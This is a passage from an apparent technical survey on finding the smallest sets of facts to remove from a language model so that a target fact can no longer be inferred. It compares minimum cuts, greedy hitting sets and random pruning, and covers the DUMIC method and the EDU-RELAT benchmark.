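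In the running example, the four supports can serve as the bags. If we connect them in a row, the bags that contain h are next to each other, and the largest bag has three facts, so the width is 2. A program can compute a smallest removal set bag by bag. For each way of deleting facts within a bag, it records the fewest deletions needed in the part of the tree already processed. When it moves to the next bag, it only needs to keep track of the facts that the two bags share.

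Here h is the only shared fact, so the program compares just two cases. If it deletes h, it hits every support except {t}, so it must also delete t, for a total of two deletions. If it keeps h, it needs one deletion for t and one for each of the other three supports, for a total of four. With ten siblings instead of two, the width is still 2 and the totals are 2 and 12. The tables for the 12 bags have 86 entries altogether, while the 23 facts have more than eight million subsets.

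With width w, each table has at most 2^(w+1) entries, so the running time grows linearly with the number of bags but exponentially with the width. A width of 20 means up to about two million entries per bag, which is manageable, but a width of 40 means up to about two trillion, which is too many. A family tree with few marriages between relatives will probably have a small width. The width may be large for a collection in which a few hundred facts about well-known people combine freely, and an auditor would have to measure it.

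Limited overlap also makes it easier to list all the minimal removal sets. Kobayashi and colleagues cite algorithms that do this with polynomial delay, meaning that the wait before each new set is at most polynomial in the size of the input. These algorithms apply when each fact occurs in a limited number of supports, or when the graph that connects each support to its facts has limited treewidth. This treewidth can be small even when the supports are large, because no bag of the tree decomposition has to hold a whole support.

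### Why small supports help

Nearly all of these guarantees improve when supports are small, since the approximation factor is d and the number of branches is dᵏ. A list of 400 facts has at most about 10.6 million supports if none has more than three facts, compared with more than 10²⁹ in the chain of siblings described earlier. Kobayashi and colleagues cite an output-polynomial algorithm for listing all minimal hitting sets when the sets to be hit have bounded size.

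Supports can be large even when every rule is short, because a derivation can apply many rules in succession. If every rule has at most two facts on its left-hand side, a derivation with j steps uses at most j + 1 listed facts. An auditor who considers only adversaries who reason in at most two steps can therefore set d = 3. The result then does not cover adversaries who use more steps, and they may still reach the target.

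Rules with a single fact on the left make an audit simpler. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, two of the ten rules that yield a "child" fact have this form. One of them derives "Camila's child is Wyatt" from "Wyatt's mother is Camila". If the model holds the fact about Wyatt's mother, that fact is a support on its own, so every removal set must include it.

### Approximating with an incomplete list

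The greedy bound compares the size of the method's result with that of a smallest hitting set of the listed supports. If the list is missing a support, the result may not be a removal set. In the running example, {t, f1, s} hits three of the four supports and is within the greedy bound for those three, but it misses {h, b, f3}. Accordingly, for practical use, He and colleagues guarantee only that none of the conflicts the program extracted remains.

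A reliable test of the remaining facts shows whether a support is missing, but the approximation guarantee also depends on the next step. The program of He and colleagues deletes a greedy hitting set of the conflicts found in the current round, never restores those facts, and then looks for new conflicts. If it treats the whole list of facts as one group, it finds one conflict per round. In the family with ten siblings, it could delete t, then f1 from {h, f1}, and then one fact for each sibling. Each deletion is optimal for the single support found in that round, but the program deletes 12 facts when two would be enough.

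An auditor can avoid this by keeping all the supports found so far and computing a new greedy hitting set from scratch after each addition. Once the list contains {h, f1} and the support through one sibling, h occurs in both and the greedy method deletes it. An argument derived here shows that the bound then applies to the final result. If the list has m supports when the deletion passes the test, the deletion has at most 1 + ln m times as many facts as a smallest hitting set of the list. As in the implicit hitting-set loop, no removal set can be smaller than that hitting set. The bound therefore holds even if the auditor never finds the remaining supports, as long as the final test is correct and the list of facts includes everything the model still holds.

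## Cutting chains of reasoning with minimum cuts

Finding a smallest removal set is hard in general, but it is easy when every support other than the target is a path of facts from the target's subject to its object. We can draw the facts as a network, with a node for each person and an edge for each fact. In the running example, h joins Camila to Xavier, and three routes lead from Xavier to Wyatt: f1 directly, f2 and s through Ana, and f3 and b through Ben. The supports {h, f1}, {h, s, f2} and {h, b, f3} are exactly the paths from Camila to Wyatt that remain after we delete t.

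A cut is a set of edges whose removal leaves no path between two chosen nodes. Every removal set therefore consists of t and a cut between Camila and Wyatt. All three paths use h, so the minimum cut is {h}, which gives the removal set {t, h}. The cuts below omit t because every removal set contains it.

### Computing a cut with maximum flow

In larger networks, a program finds a minimum cut by computing a maximum flow. It gives each edge a capacity equal to the penalty for deleting that edge's fact, then computes the most water that could run from the subject to the object without exceeding any capacity. All the water has to cross every cut, so no flow can exceed the total capacity of any cut. If a flow equals the capacity of a cut, the flow is therefore a maximum and the cut is a minimum. Ford and Fulkerson proved in 1956 that the maximum flow always equals the capacity of the minimum cut.

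The program repeatedly finds a path with spare capacity and sends as much flow as it can along it, rerouting earlier flow if necessary. When no such path is left, it collects the nodes it can still reach from the subject through edges with spare capacity. The edges leading out of this group form a minimum cut. If every fact in the running example has capacity 1, one unit of flow fills h, so the group contains only Camila and the only edge leading out is h.

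*Resilience for Regular Path Queries* (Amarilli, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2024) cites a minimum-cut algorithm whose running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. This is fast enough for lists of many thousands of facts.

The cut can change when facts have different costs. Suppose a developer wants to spare the facts that the model holds most confidently, and sets the costs at 0.95 for h, 0.3 for f1, 0.2 for s, 0.3 for b, and 0.9 each for f2 and f3. The maximum flow is then as follows:

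| Path | Fact that limits the flow | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| h, f1 | f1 | 0.3 |
| h, f2, s | s | 0.2 |
| h, f3, b | b | 0.3 |

The total flow is 0.8, which leaves 0.15 of h's capacity unused. The program can reach Xavier, Ana and Ben from Camila, but not Wyatt, because all three edges into Wyatt are full. The minimum cut is therefore {f1, s, b}, with a capacity of 0.8, compared with 0.95 for {h}. The developer deletes three weakly held facts and keeps the fact about Camila's marriage. If h's capacity were less than 0.8, the minimum cut would be {h} again.

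### Which rules allow this shortcut

Database researchers have studied which queries they can handle with minimum cuts. In *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility*, Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2015) define the resilience of a yes-or-no query as the smallest number of stored rows whose deletion changes the answer from yes to no. If the query asks whether a rule's left-hand side holds, its resilience is the smallest number of facts a developer must delete to block the rule.

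Their main theorem covers queries that use each relation only once. Such a query is easy if its conditions can be ordered so that each variable occurs only in consecutive conditions. An example is "X sings in the choir, X is a friend of Y, and Y plays in the chess club". The network for this query has an edge for each choir membership, then one for each friendship, then one for each chess club membership. Every path through the network is one way of satisfying the query, so a minimum cut is a smallest set of facts whose deletion makes the query false.

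The previous section encoded vertex cover with a very similar rule, in which both friends belong to the same club. That rule uses the membership relation twice, so one person's membership can be the first condition in one support and the last in another. The network would then need two edges for a single fact.

Queries can also be hard without repeating a relation. Freire and colleagues prove that resilience is NP-complete for a triangle such as "X supplies Y, Y funds Z, and Z advises X". They attribute this to a pattern they call a triad, which is a set of three conditions where any two are linked by a chain of shared variables that avoids every variable in the third.

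Before looking for triads, Freire and colleagues set aside any condition that contains all the variables of another condition and at least one more. If a triad remains, resilience is NP-complete; otherwise, a minimum cut solves the problem. If we add "X is a bank" to the triangle, deleting the fact that a company is a bank blocks at least as much as deleting one of its supply or advice links, so we can set the supply and advice conditions aside. The bank and funding conditions that remain are too few to form a triad, so adding the bank condition makes a hard query solvable by minimum cut.

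A triad still makes resilience NP-complete when a query repeats a relation, according to *New Results for the Complexity of Resilience for Binary Conjunctive Queries* (2019). However, the rule about two friends in one club is hard even though it has no triad, so a query without a triad is no longer guaranteed to be easy.

The family rules also fall outside the theorem, because they can apply repeatedly. Amarilli and colleagues study queries for a path whose relations follow one of a set of permitted sequences. They prove that a minimum cut suffices if, whenever two permitted sequences contain the same relation, the first sequence up to that relation, continued with the rest of the second, is also permitted.

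The running example meets this condition. Every derivation of the target goes from Camila to a husband, from the husband to one of his children, and then through any number of sibling facts to Wyatt. Any path of this form is also a derivation. A minimum cut therefore finds a smallest removal set for the three family rules, even in a larger family. The network must record which relation each path used last so that it contains only paths of this form.

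The condition fails if the sequences a, x, b and c, x, d are permitted but a, x, d is not. A single x fact can then belong to both kinds of path, and the network needs a second copy of the fact to distinguish how a path reached it. Amarilli and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard. Their paths may start and end anywhere, but the result also holds for paths from one subject to one object if protected facts link the subject to every possible start and every possible end to the object. Every path query they know to have a fast solution reduces to network flow.

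### Cutting only short paths

An auditor may want to block only short derivations, assuming that an adversary combines just a few facts. This can save many deletions. Suppose the subject is linked to the object by one path of two facts and 100 separate paths of ten facts each. Blocking the short path takes one deletion, while blocking all 101 paths takes 101.

*Max Flow and Min Cut with bounded-length paths* (Mahjoub and McCormick, 2010) shows that an ordinary minimum cut still works if the limit is at most three facts. Each person between the subject and the object on such a path has a direct link to at least one of them. We therefore build a new network with two rows of people, the first for those linked to the subject and the second for those linked to the object. A person with both links appears in both rows, and an undeletable edge joins the two entries. Facts between people in the rows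 lead only from the first row to the second, so no path can use more than three facts.

The problem becomes NP-hard once the limit reaches four facts. Baier, Erlebach and colleagues prove in *Length-Bounded Cuts and Flows* that, for any limit of four or more, even finding a cut within a factor of 1.1377 of the smallest is NP-hard. They prove the same for limits of five or more when each deletion removes a person and all the facts about them.

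In an example from Mahjoub and McCormick, three deletable facts form a path from the subject to the object, and each has a detour of two protected facts. A path of at most four facts can take at most one detour, so it uses at least two of the three deletable facts. Ignoring the protected facts, the minimal supports are the three pairs of deletable facts, so choosing which facts to delete is the vertex-cover problem for a triangle. Two deletions are necessary and sufficient. Without the length limit, no cut exists, because a path that takes all three detours contains only protected facts.

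With the two-fact rules considered earlier, a two-step derivation uses at most three facts. When all the supports are paths, an auditor can therefore quickly find a smallest set of facts that blocks every two-step derivation. Three-step derivations can use four facts, and no fast exact method is known for that case. Mahjoub and McCormick give an approximation that finds a set no larger than the length limit times the minimum size, the same factor as for deleting whole supports.

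### DUMIC

Wang and colleagues used minimum cuts to choose which facts to remove from Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. Their method, DUMIC (Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts), searches the model for paths, discards those that do not support the target, and computes a cut of the rest, without needing written rules.

The search starts at the target's subject and prompts the model for related facts. It collects the people and things mentioned in the answer, then uses the Jacobian lens, which decodes words from a model's inner layers, to find others that the answer leaves out. For each candidate, it prompts the model to say whether a relation links the candidate to the current person or thing, and extends the path if the model names one. It explores all paths of one length before longer ones. At the last permitted step, it checks only for a direct link to the target's object. The search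 took an average of 80 seconds per target on Qwen and 158 on Gemma.

A path between the subject and the object may be irrelevant to the target. A language model therefore judges, from the facts on each path alone, whether they support the target. Each fact also becomes a multiple-choice question, and a path is kept only if the model answers all its questions correctly and confidently enough.

DUMIC then merges the surviving paths into one network and computes a minimum cut, weighting each fact by the model's confidence in it. Confidence is only a rough measure of what a deletion would damage, since many other conclusions may depend on a low-confidence fact and few on a high-confidence one.

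Wang and colleagues compared three sets of facts for 100 targets per model: the targets alone, the targets with the cuts, and the targets with every fact in the networks. They trained each model on each set with five unlearning methods. The following table gives averages over the methods, calculated here from the published scores:

| Model | Facts removed | Number of facts | Forgetting | Nearby facts | Reasoning |
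|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Targets | 100 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Qwen | Targets and cuts | 236 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Qwen | Targets and whole networks | 616 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Gemma | Targets | 100 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemma | Targets and cuts | 232 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Gemma | Targets and whole networks | 639 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

"Forgetting" is the score described earlier, which reaches 1 when every supporting chain is broken. "Nearby facts" is the share of questions about neighbouring facts that the model answers as it did before training. "Reasoning" is accuracy on a standard set of reasoning tasks, on which the original models scored 0.90 and 0.81.

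On Qwen, removing only the cuts caused almost as much forgetting as removing the whole networks and did less damage to nearby facts. On Gemma, removing the whole networks ruined the model under two of the five methods, gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (which treats statements of the unwanted facts as examples of bad answers). Both gave a perfect forgetting score of 1 but scored zero on nearby facts and reasoning. The forgetting score counts a chain as broken if the model gets any of its facts wrong, so a model that answers nothing correctly gets a perfect score. These two results inflate the average forgetting score of 0.80.

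With the cuts, gradient ascent on Gemma scored 0.69 for forgetting, 0.91 for nearby facts and 0.70 for reasoning. A general-knowledge test alone would not have revealed the collapse, since the collapsed model scored 0.74 on it and the original 0.76. That test ranked the given answers by their likelihood under the model, whereas the reasoning tasks required the model to write out its answers.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the improvement over removing only the targets came from the larger number of training examples by expanding the target-only set for Qwen to 236 examples. The cuts still produced more forgetting with all five methods, by 0.03 to 0.17, so choosing supporting facts has an effect beyond that of adding examples. The cuts also did more damage to nearby facts with every method.

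### Where the reduction fails

Merging verified paths into a network can create unverified paths. Suppose Ada and Leo both work at a hospital and both sit on its board, and that people count as colleagues if they are both on the staff or both on the board. The target is that Leo is Ada's colleague. Deleting Ada's staff job and Leo's board seat blocks it. But in the network, Ada's board seat and Leo's staff job still form a path through the hospital, so a cut has to delete both facts about Ada or both about Leo. If Ada's staff job and Leo's board seat each have weight 0.2 and the other two facts each have weight 0.9, the minimum-weight removal set has a total weight of 0.4, while the minimum cut has a total weight of 1.1.

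Splitting the hospital into one node for the staff and one for the board solves the problem here, but it would not work if the two paths shared a fact. The integer program described earlier avoids this problem by using the verified paths themselves as supports. With about 20 paths per target, the program is small, and its solution never requires more deletion than the cut. However, an unverified path may be a real support that the search missed, in which case the cut's extra deletions are useful.

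DUMIC also computes a separate cut for each target, but removing several targets together can be hard even when removing each one alone is easy. Suppose five people have the same mother, and the developer wants to remove five sibling facts that link them in a ring. If siblings can be deduced only from a shared mother, each target has one indirect support, the two facts that state who the siblings' mother is. Deleting either fact blocks that target, but blocking all five requires a vertex cover of the ring, which means three deletions. Larger families can encode any graph in this way, so the combined problem is NP-hard.

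Some supports contain no path. Suppose it is common knowledge that Camila, Rosa and Dana each have one child, and that the three children are Wyatt, Leo and Mia. Anyone who learns that Rosa's child is Leo and Dana's is Mia can conclude that Camila's is Wyatt. Neither fact mentions Camila or Wyatt, so a search for paths between them would find nothing to cut. A cut still breaks the support when a rule requires a path plus a fact about someone on it, such as that Xavier married only once.

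Qian and colleagues included such reasoning by elimination in their tests. On Qwen3-32B, five of the six unlearning methods reduced accuracy less on elimination questions than on questions that chain facts together. Negative preference optimisation reduced accuracy by 16 per cent on elimination questions and 66 per cent on chained ones. Elimination leaves few possible answers, so guessing may explain part of the difference.

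Even when every support is a path, the cut is optimal only for the network that the search found. The search kept 1,376 paths on Gemma and 2,618 on Qwen, while a reference network built from the text of the Harry Potter books gave 2,794 and 3,197, respectively. Without the Jacobian lens, the search kept only 828 paths on Gemma.

With the confidence weights used above, a search that misses the path through Ben would find the cut {f1, s}, which fails for the reason given earlier. If all facts had equal weight, the cut would be {h}, which also blocks the missed path. Weighting facts by confidence can therefore make a cut less robust, because the cut may contain several weakly held facts that each block only one path instead of one firmly held fact that every path needs.

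Incomplete searches may also explain why DUMIC became less effective as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average forgetting score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search found a smaller share of the supporting paths for the added targets. From 50 to 200 targets, the score for gradient ascent fell from 0.99 to 0.84, while the score for SimNPO, a simpler form of negative preference optimisation, fell from almost 1 to 0.49. The methods trained on the same cuts, so missed paths alone cannot account for this difference, and some of the facts in the cuts probably survived the training.

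## Random pruning compared with systematic diagnosis

Minimum cuts depend on the form of the rules, but the procedure Wu and colleagues published in October 2024 works with any rules in which a combination of facts yields one conclusion. It needs neither a list of supports nor an optimiser. It builds a removal set by random choices, prunes it in random order, and repeats both steps with new random numbers.

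### How the procedure works

The first algorithm builds a set W by working backwards from the target:

1. Put the target into W.
2. Pick a random member of W that the program has not yet examined, and find every rule instance that yields it from facts in the closure of the full list.
3. Go through these instances in random order. If W contains none of the facts on an instance's left-hand side, add one of them at random.
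4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the program has examined every member of W, then return the members that are on the list.

W can include conclusions that follow from the list but are not on it. Nobody can delete such a conclusion directly, but examining it leads the program to listed facts that support it. When the program stops, every rule instance that yields a member of W has a member of W on its left-hand side. The facts outside W therefore cannot yield anything in W, including the target.

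In the running example, only one rule instance yields t, and its left-hand side consists of h and f1. The program adds one of these to the removal set, choosing each with probability 1/2. If it adds h, it stops with {t, h}, because no rule yields a "husband" fact. If it adds f1, it finds two rule instances that yield f1, and it adds either s or f2 from one and either b or f3 from the other. Each of the four larger removal sets therefore has a probability of 1/8.

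All five possible results are minimal here, but in other cases the result may not be. Suppose there is one rule for each of the six supports from the example where the greedy method fails: {u, w, x}, {u, w, y}, {u, p}, {v, w, x}, {v, w, y} and {v, q}. The program might visit {u, p} first and pick p, then visit {u, w, x} and pick u. Deleting p is then unnecessary, because u also hits {u, p}.

The second algorithm removes such excess by going through the set in random order and restoring each fact that doesn't make the target derivable again. Wu and colleagues repeat the pass until it restores nothing, but one pass is enough because derivability is monotonic. The same is true when the deletion method shrinks a set to a support.

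The third algorithm runs the other two once for each of a chosen number of random seeds and collects the different results. These seeds are starting values for the random-number generator and are unrelated to MARCO's seeds, which are the sets of facts it tests. Wu and colleagues do not report how many seeds they used. For more than half of the facts in their benchmark, the procedure found between 6 and 17 minimal removal sets.

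### Recall and accuracy

Since computing recall exactly is NP-hard, Wu and colleagues estimate it from the collected sets. Let K be the list of facts, U the facts that an unlearning method removed, and U* the minimal removal set of which U covers the largest share. Recall is that share, and accuracy is the proportion of the facts outside U* that the model still holds:

accuracy = |K ∖ (U* ∪ U)| / |K ∖ U*|.

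If a method removes exactly one minimal removal set, its recall and accuracy are both 1. Removing everything also gives a recall of 1, but an accuracy of 0.

The definition sometimes allows more than one accuracy. Suppose a method removes t, h, f1, s and b. This covers both {t, h} and {t, f1, s, b} completely, so either can serve as U*. The accuracy is 2/5 if U* is {t, h}, because the model has kept two of the other five facts, and 2/3 if U* is {t, f1, s, b}, because it has kept two of the other three. A benchmark should therefore specify how it breaks ties.

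### The EDU-RELAT benchmark

EDU-RELAT, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, contains the 400 family relations and 48 rules mentioned earlier, plus 300 facts about the birth years, birthplaces and jobs of the same fictitious people, who span four generations. The researchers invented these people because real collections of facts had too many gaps. One listed country A as a neighbour of country B but not B as a neighbour of A. They also had difficulty finding prompts that reliably show whether a model holds a real fact.

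They trained the four models to memorise all 700 facts as questions and answers. There were 55 targets, five for each of 11 relations. Two of the four unlearning methods, gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO), were described earlier. The task-vector method overtrains a copy of the model on the target, then moves the original model's parameters in the opposite direction. "Who's Harry Potter" also overtrains a copy, then lowers the probability of words that the copy favours more than the original does.

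Every method has a setting for how strongly it unlearns. Wu and colleagues varied this setting for each target. The average accuracies at a recall of at least 0.8 were as follows:

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

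An accuracy of 0.77 means the model lost about 160 of its 700 facts to forget one. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much loss, so most of the damage came from raising recall to 0.8. With gradient ascent on the two Llama models, accuracy was above 0.8 for biographical facts but only about 0.6 for family relations, which resemble the target more closely.

"Who's Harry Potter" did badly because it never lowers the probability of a word that the overtrained copy does not favour. This limits its effect, so even a setting of 100 million did not make the model lose more facts.

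The other three methods did better on the two Llama models, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters, than on the two smaller ones, which have 1.3 and 1.5 billion. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models better capture how facts are related. The models also differ in age and training data, so size may not be the reason. All four are small and old by 2026 standards, so the experiments on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B are better evidence about current models.

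### What random pruning guarantees

The program always returns a minimal removal set, and it can return any such set. The second claim is derived here. Let D be any minimal removal set, and let L be the set of facts that disappear from the closure when D is deleted. The target is in L. If a rule instance yields a member of L, at least one of its left-hand facts must also be in L, since otherwise they would all survive and yield that member again. The program can therefore make every pick from L.

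Suppose it does. Then the only listed facts in L are the members of D, because every other listed fact remains on the list after the deletion. The program therefore returns a removal set contained in D. Since D is minimal, that set is D itself, and pruning leaves it unchanged. Each minimal removal set thus has a positive probability of being returned, and with enough seeds the procedure will almost certainly find them all, although the number of seeds needed can be very large.

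Rodler notes that Reiter's tree can list every minimal diagnosis in order of preference. Random pruning also returns only minimal sets, but it returns them in no order of preference, is guaranteed to find them all only as the number of runs approaches infinity, and provides no way to tell when it has done so.

A sample of removal sets can make recall look too low but never too high, because the maximum over some of the sets cannot exceed the maximum over all of them. The error in accuracy can go either way. Suppose the procedure has used one seed and found only {t, f1, s, b}:

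| Deleted facts | True recall | Sampled recall | True accuracy | Sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t, h | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 2/3 |
| t, h, f1, s | 1 | 3/4 | 3/5 | 2/3 |

Both deletions make the target underivable, but neither gets a recall of 1. One run of forward chaining would have shown that both succeeded, so an auditor should run that check first and use the sample only for deletions that fail it.

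As shown earlier, the target remains derivable whenever true recall is below 1. Whether such failures can pass a threshold of 0.8 depends on the size of the removal sets. If no set has more than four facts, a method that misses at least one fact of each set has a recall of at most 3/4, so only complete successes reach 0.8. If a set has five or more facts, as the larger ones in EDU-RELAT do, a method can miss one and still pass.

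As noted earlier, the threshold probably makes deep unlearning look less damaging than it is. Sampling has the opposite effect, because if the sample understates recall, the method has to remove more facts before its score reaches 0.8. The published numbers don't show which effect is larger, but Reiter's tree could for targets with few enough minimal removal sets to list.

### The odds of finding the smallest set

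If one seed finds a given removal set with probability p, then n seeds all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In the running example, p is 1/2 for {t, h}, so five seeds find that set 97 per cent of the time. Twenty seeds find all five sets only about 74 per cent of the time.

The family with ten siblings has 1,025 minimal removal sets, but finding the smallest is no harder because the program still picks h with probability 1/2 at the first step. The number of minimal removal sets is therefore a poor guide to how many seeds are needed to find the smallest one.

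Random pruning is much less likely to find the smallest removal set when it involves several independent choices. Suppose ten separate groups of six facts lead to the same target, each with the same structure as h, f1, s, f2, b and f3. The list then has 61 facts including t. A minimal removal set contains t and breaks each group in one of five ways, so there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 such sets. The smallest has 11 facts, t and the ten copies of h, while the largest have 31. With one seed, the procedure finds the smallest set only if it picks h in all ten groups, which has a probability of 1/1,024. With 1,000 seeds, it finds that set about 62 per cent of the time.

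Systematic methods find it immediately. The greedy method deletes the ten copies of h first, because each belongs to three supports and every other fact belongs to one, and then deletes t. Since the groups share no facts, an auditor can also solve each group separately and combine the ten answers.

Measured recall can be much too low if the sample misses the smallest set. Suppose an unlearning method has removed exactly those 11 facts. Without this set, the best match the sample can contain breaks nine groups through h and the tenth with three other facts. The method has removed 10 of the 13 facts in that match, a recall of 0.77. With 1,000 seeds, a perfect deletion therefore has a 38 per cent chance of falling below the threshold of 0.8. But a method that overlooks one of the ten copies of h has a true recall of 10/11, or 0.91, and passes even though the target is still derivable.

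Wu and colleagues take the 6 to 17 sets they found for most targets as a sign that their approximation is good. But a varied sample can also mean that most of the sets are missing. In the example with ten groups, 1,000 seeds would return more than 990 different sets on average, but these would be only about one in ten thousand of the sets that exist.

A better indication is how often the results repeat. Under the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next seed will return a new set is roughly the number of sets found exactly once divided by the number of seeds. If 200 seeds return 12 distinct sets, each several times, the sets not yet found have little combined probability. There may still be many of them, and one may be the best match for the method under test.

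### SAFARI, a random search for faulty components

Engineers have used random pruning for diagnosis too. Feldman, Provan and van Gemund (2014) present an algorithm called SAFARI in *Approximate Model-Based Diagnosis Using Greedy Stochastic Search*. It gets a random, usually oversized diagnosis from a SAT solver. It then marks randomly chosen faulty components as healthy, one at a time, and undoes any change that contradicts the observations. After a set number of consecutive failures, it starts again from another random diagnosis.

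Feldman and colleagues prove two results that correspond to those above. If SAFARI is allowed as many failures as there are components, each run returns a minimal diagnosis, and the chance of finding every minimal diagnosis approaches 1 as the number of runs grows. Both results hold when a faulty component can behave in any way, which makes the problem monotonic, like a removal audit with fixed rules.

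The number of failures SAFARI permits before stopping affects how close its result is to a minimal diagnosis. Suppose a device has 100 components and its only minimal diagnosis is a single component. If SAFARI starts with every component declared faulty and stops at its first failure, it is equally likely to stop after any number of successes from 0 to 99. On average, about half of the components remain declared faulty unnecessarily, which a full pass over the list would avoid.

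A removal audit could also start by deleting all seven facts of the running example, then try to restore them in random order. The program can restore everything that comes before h, because nothing yields the target without h. It must then leave h deleted if f1, both s and f2, or both b and f3 came earlier. This happens in 456 of the 720 possible orders of the six facts other than t, so a run returns {t, h} with probability 19/30, or 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the procedure of Wu and colleagues.

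With several groups of facts, this small advantage multiplies. The following comparison is derived here:

| Problem | Starting set | Chance per seed | Seeds for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | Built backwards from the target | 1/2 | 5 |
| Running example | All facts | 19/30 | 3 |
| Ten groups | Built backwards from the target | 1/1,024 | 3,067 |
| Ten groups | All facts | 1/96 | 288 |
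| Twenty groups | Built backwards from the target | 1/1,048,576 | 3.1 million |
| Twenty groups | All facts | 1/9,276 | 28,000 |

A run that starts with all the facts takes more tests. With ten groups, it averages 61 tests instead of 21, but the total needed for a 95 per cent chance is still lower, at about 18,000 tests instead of 64,000.

The advantage can also reverse. Suppose the target follows from h and an unlisted conclusion c, and c follows from either of two separate sets of nine facts. Building the set backwards gives {t, h} half the time, because the program chooses between h and c. Starting from all the facts gives {t, h} only 15 per cent of the time, because h stays deleted only if all nine facts of one set come before it in the random order. An auditor who expects long supports should therefore use the rules to build the starting set.

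Feldman and colleagues estimate that SAFARI finds a given diagnosis of k components among n with probability 1/C(n, k), which strongly favours small diagnoses. This is a lower bound, because it counts only the orders in which the k components come last, and a component in the diagnosis can also come earlier and fail the test. For {t, h} among seven facts, the estimate is 1/21, far below the actual probability of 19/30.

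They also conclude, not quite correctly, that diagnoses of equal size are equally likely. For example, if the supports for four facts a, b, c and d are {a, b}, {b, c} and {c, d}, random pruning that starts from all four facts returns {a, c} and {b, d} with probability 3/8 each, but {b, c} with probability 1/4. Smaller sets tend to be more likely, but the structure of the supports also matters.

Feldman and colleagues tested SAFARI on 14 standard circuits, the largest of which have thousands of gates. With a one-minute limit, it found a diagnosis in every test. On the six largest circuits, one of two complete algorithms found none, and the other succeeded in 1.1 to 6.1 per cent of the tests. The comparison favours SAFARI because it can return any diagnosis, whereas the complete algorithms look for the best one first.

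SAFARI's diagnoses were usually close to the smallest possible. Where one faulty component was enough to explain the readings, they averaged 1 to 1.66 components, depending on the circuit. Where two were needed, they averaged 2 to 3.27. These runs allowed only eight consecutive failures and four restarts.

Another experiment ran SAFARI ten times for every smallest diagnosis known to exist, with a full pass in each run. SAFARI found between 78.5 and 100 per cent of the smallest diagnoses, depending on the circuit, but for one circuit it found none for 13.1 per cent of the observations. All these figures are for circuits whose faulty components could behave in any way.

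SAFARI's speed advantage over exact methods has probably shrunk since then. In the 2025 comparison described earlier, the implicit hitting-set loop found the smallest diagnoses for most of the faulty ISCAS85 circuits. SAFARI's ten largest circuits also came from ISCAS85. However, the loop had 30 minutes per circuit instead of one, and its problems combined many failed tests.

### A shuffled list does not give a random sample

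An auditor could also use a sample of removal sets to estimate properties of the whole collection, such as the share of sets that contain a given fact. In the running example, h belongs to one of the five minimal removal sets, or 20 per cent. But it appears in 50 per cent of the sets returned by Wu and colleagues' procedure, and in 63 per cent if pruning starts from all the facts. Both procedures make random choices, but neither is equally likely to return each minimal removal set.

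Rodler (2022), in *Random vs. Best-First*, measured the effect of such biases on eight faulty knowledge bases, which had between 7 and 1,782 minimal diagnoses each. Rodler drew truly random samples from a complete list of the minimal diagnoses and compared them with samples of the most probable diagnoses, samples of the least probable ones, and approximate versions of all three kinds of sample. The approximate random samples came from running inverse QuickXplain on a shuffled input list.

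That last method is closely related to random pruning. For a given order of the facts, inverse QuickXplain returns the same set as a pruning pass that starts with all the facts deleted and restores them from the end of the list. Shuffling the list therefore has the same effect as pruning in random order, except that the program in Rodler's study also blocks certain elements so that each call returns a new diagnosis.

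In one test, Rodler compared how well samples predict the share of diagnoses that a measurement would rule out. Truly random samples did best overall, and with 20 or more diagnoses, all their correlations with the correct values were at least 0.9. Samples from shuffled lists did worst overall. Rodler concludes that shuffling does not simulate random selection.

Better estimates did not always lead to faster diagnosis. Across all the experiments, isolating the fault took the fewest measurements with samples of the most probable diagnoses. In one case with 50 diagnoses per sample, however, it took 58 measurements with these samples and only 25 with truly random ones. Samples from shuffled lists gave poor estimates but required the fewest measurements overall at sample sizes of 20 and 50.

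Unlike either of these tests, recall depends on the one removal set that best matches what the unlearning method removed. Neither a representative sample nor a list of the smallest sets is designed to contain that set. A better approach, derived here, is to choose the pruning order based on the method's deletions. The program starts with every fact deleted, restores the facts the model still holds, and only then tries to restore those the method removed.

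If the target is underivable, the program can restore everything the model still holds, so the final set lies within the method's deletions and the first run gives the correct recall of 1. The approach can also help with failed deletions. When the method deletes t, f1 and s, the true recall is 3/4, and a run in this order finds it with probability 2/3, compared with 1/4 per seed for the procedure of Wu and colleagues.

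### When random pruning is good enough

No published study appears to compare random pruning with systematic diagnosis on unlearning data. Wang and colleagues did not compare their minimum cuts with randomly pruned sets. The benchmark in *GONE* tests whether unlearning methods let removed facts leak through chains of related facts up to three steps away, but it does not test ways to compute removal sets. The case for either approach therefore rests on the derivations above and on results from circuits and knowledge bases.

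A direct comparison would be easy to run on EDU-RELAT, since the facts, rules and code are public, but it would require a careful choice of targets. Pill and de Kleer give an example in *Assessing Diagnosis Algorithms* with four components, one of which causes 88.9 per cent of all failures. If a test includes each component equally often, an algorithm that recognises only the three rare faults scores 75 per cent, while one that recognises only the common fault scores 25 per cent, although the second is far more useful.

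EDU-RELAT has a similar imbalance, with five targets for each relation even though "child", "father" and "mother" are the most common relations in the data. Pill and de Kleer also point out that a randomized algorithm has to be run several times on each problem. For random pruning, this means reporting how much recall varies between sets of seeds.

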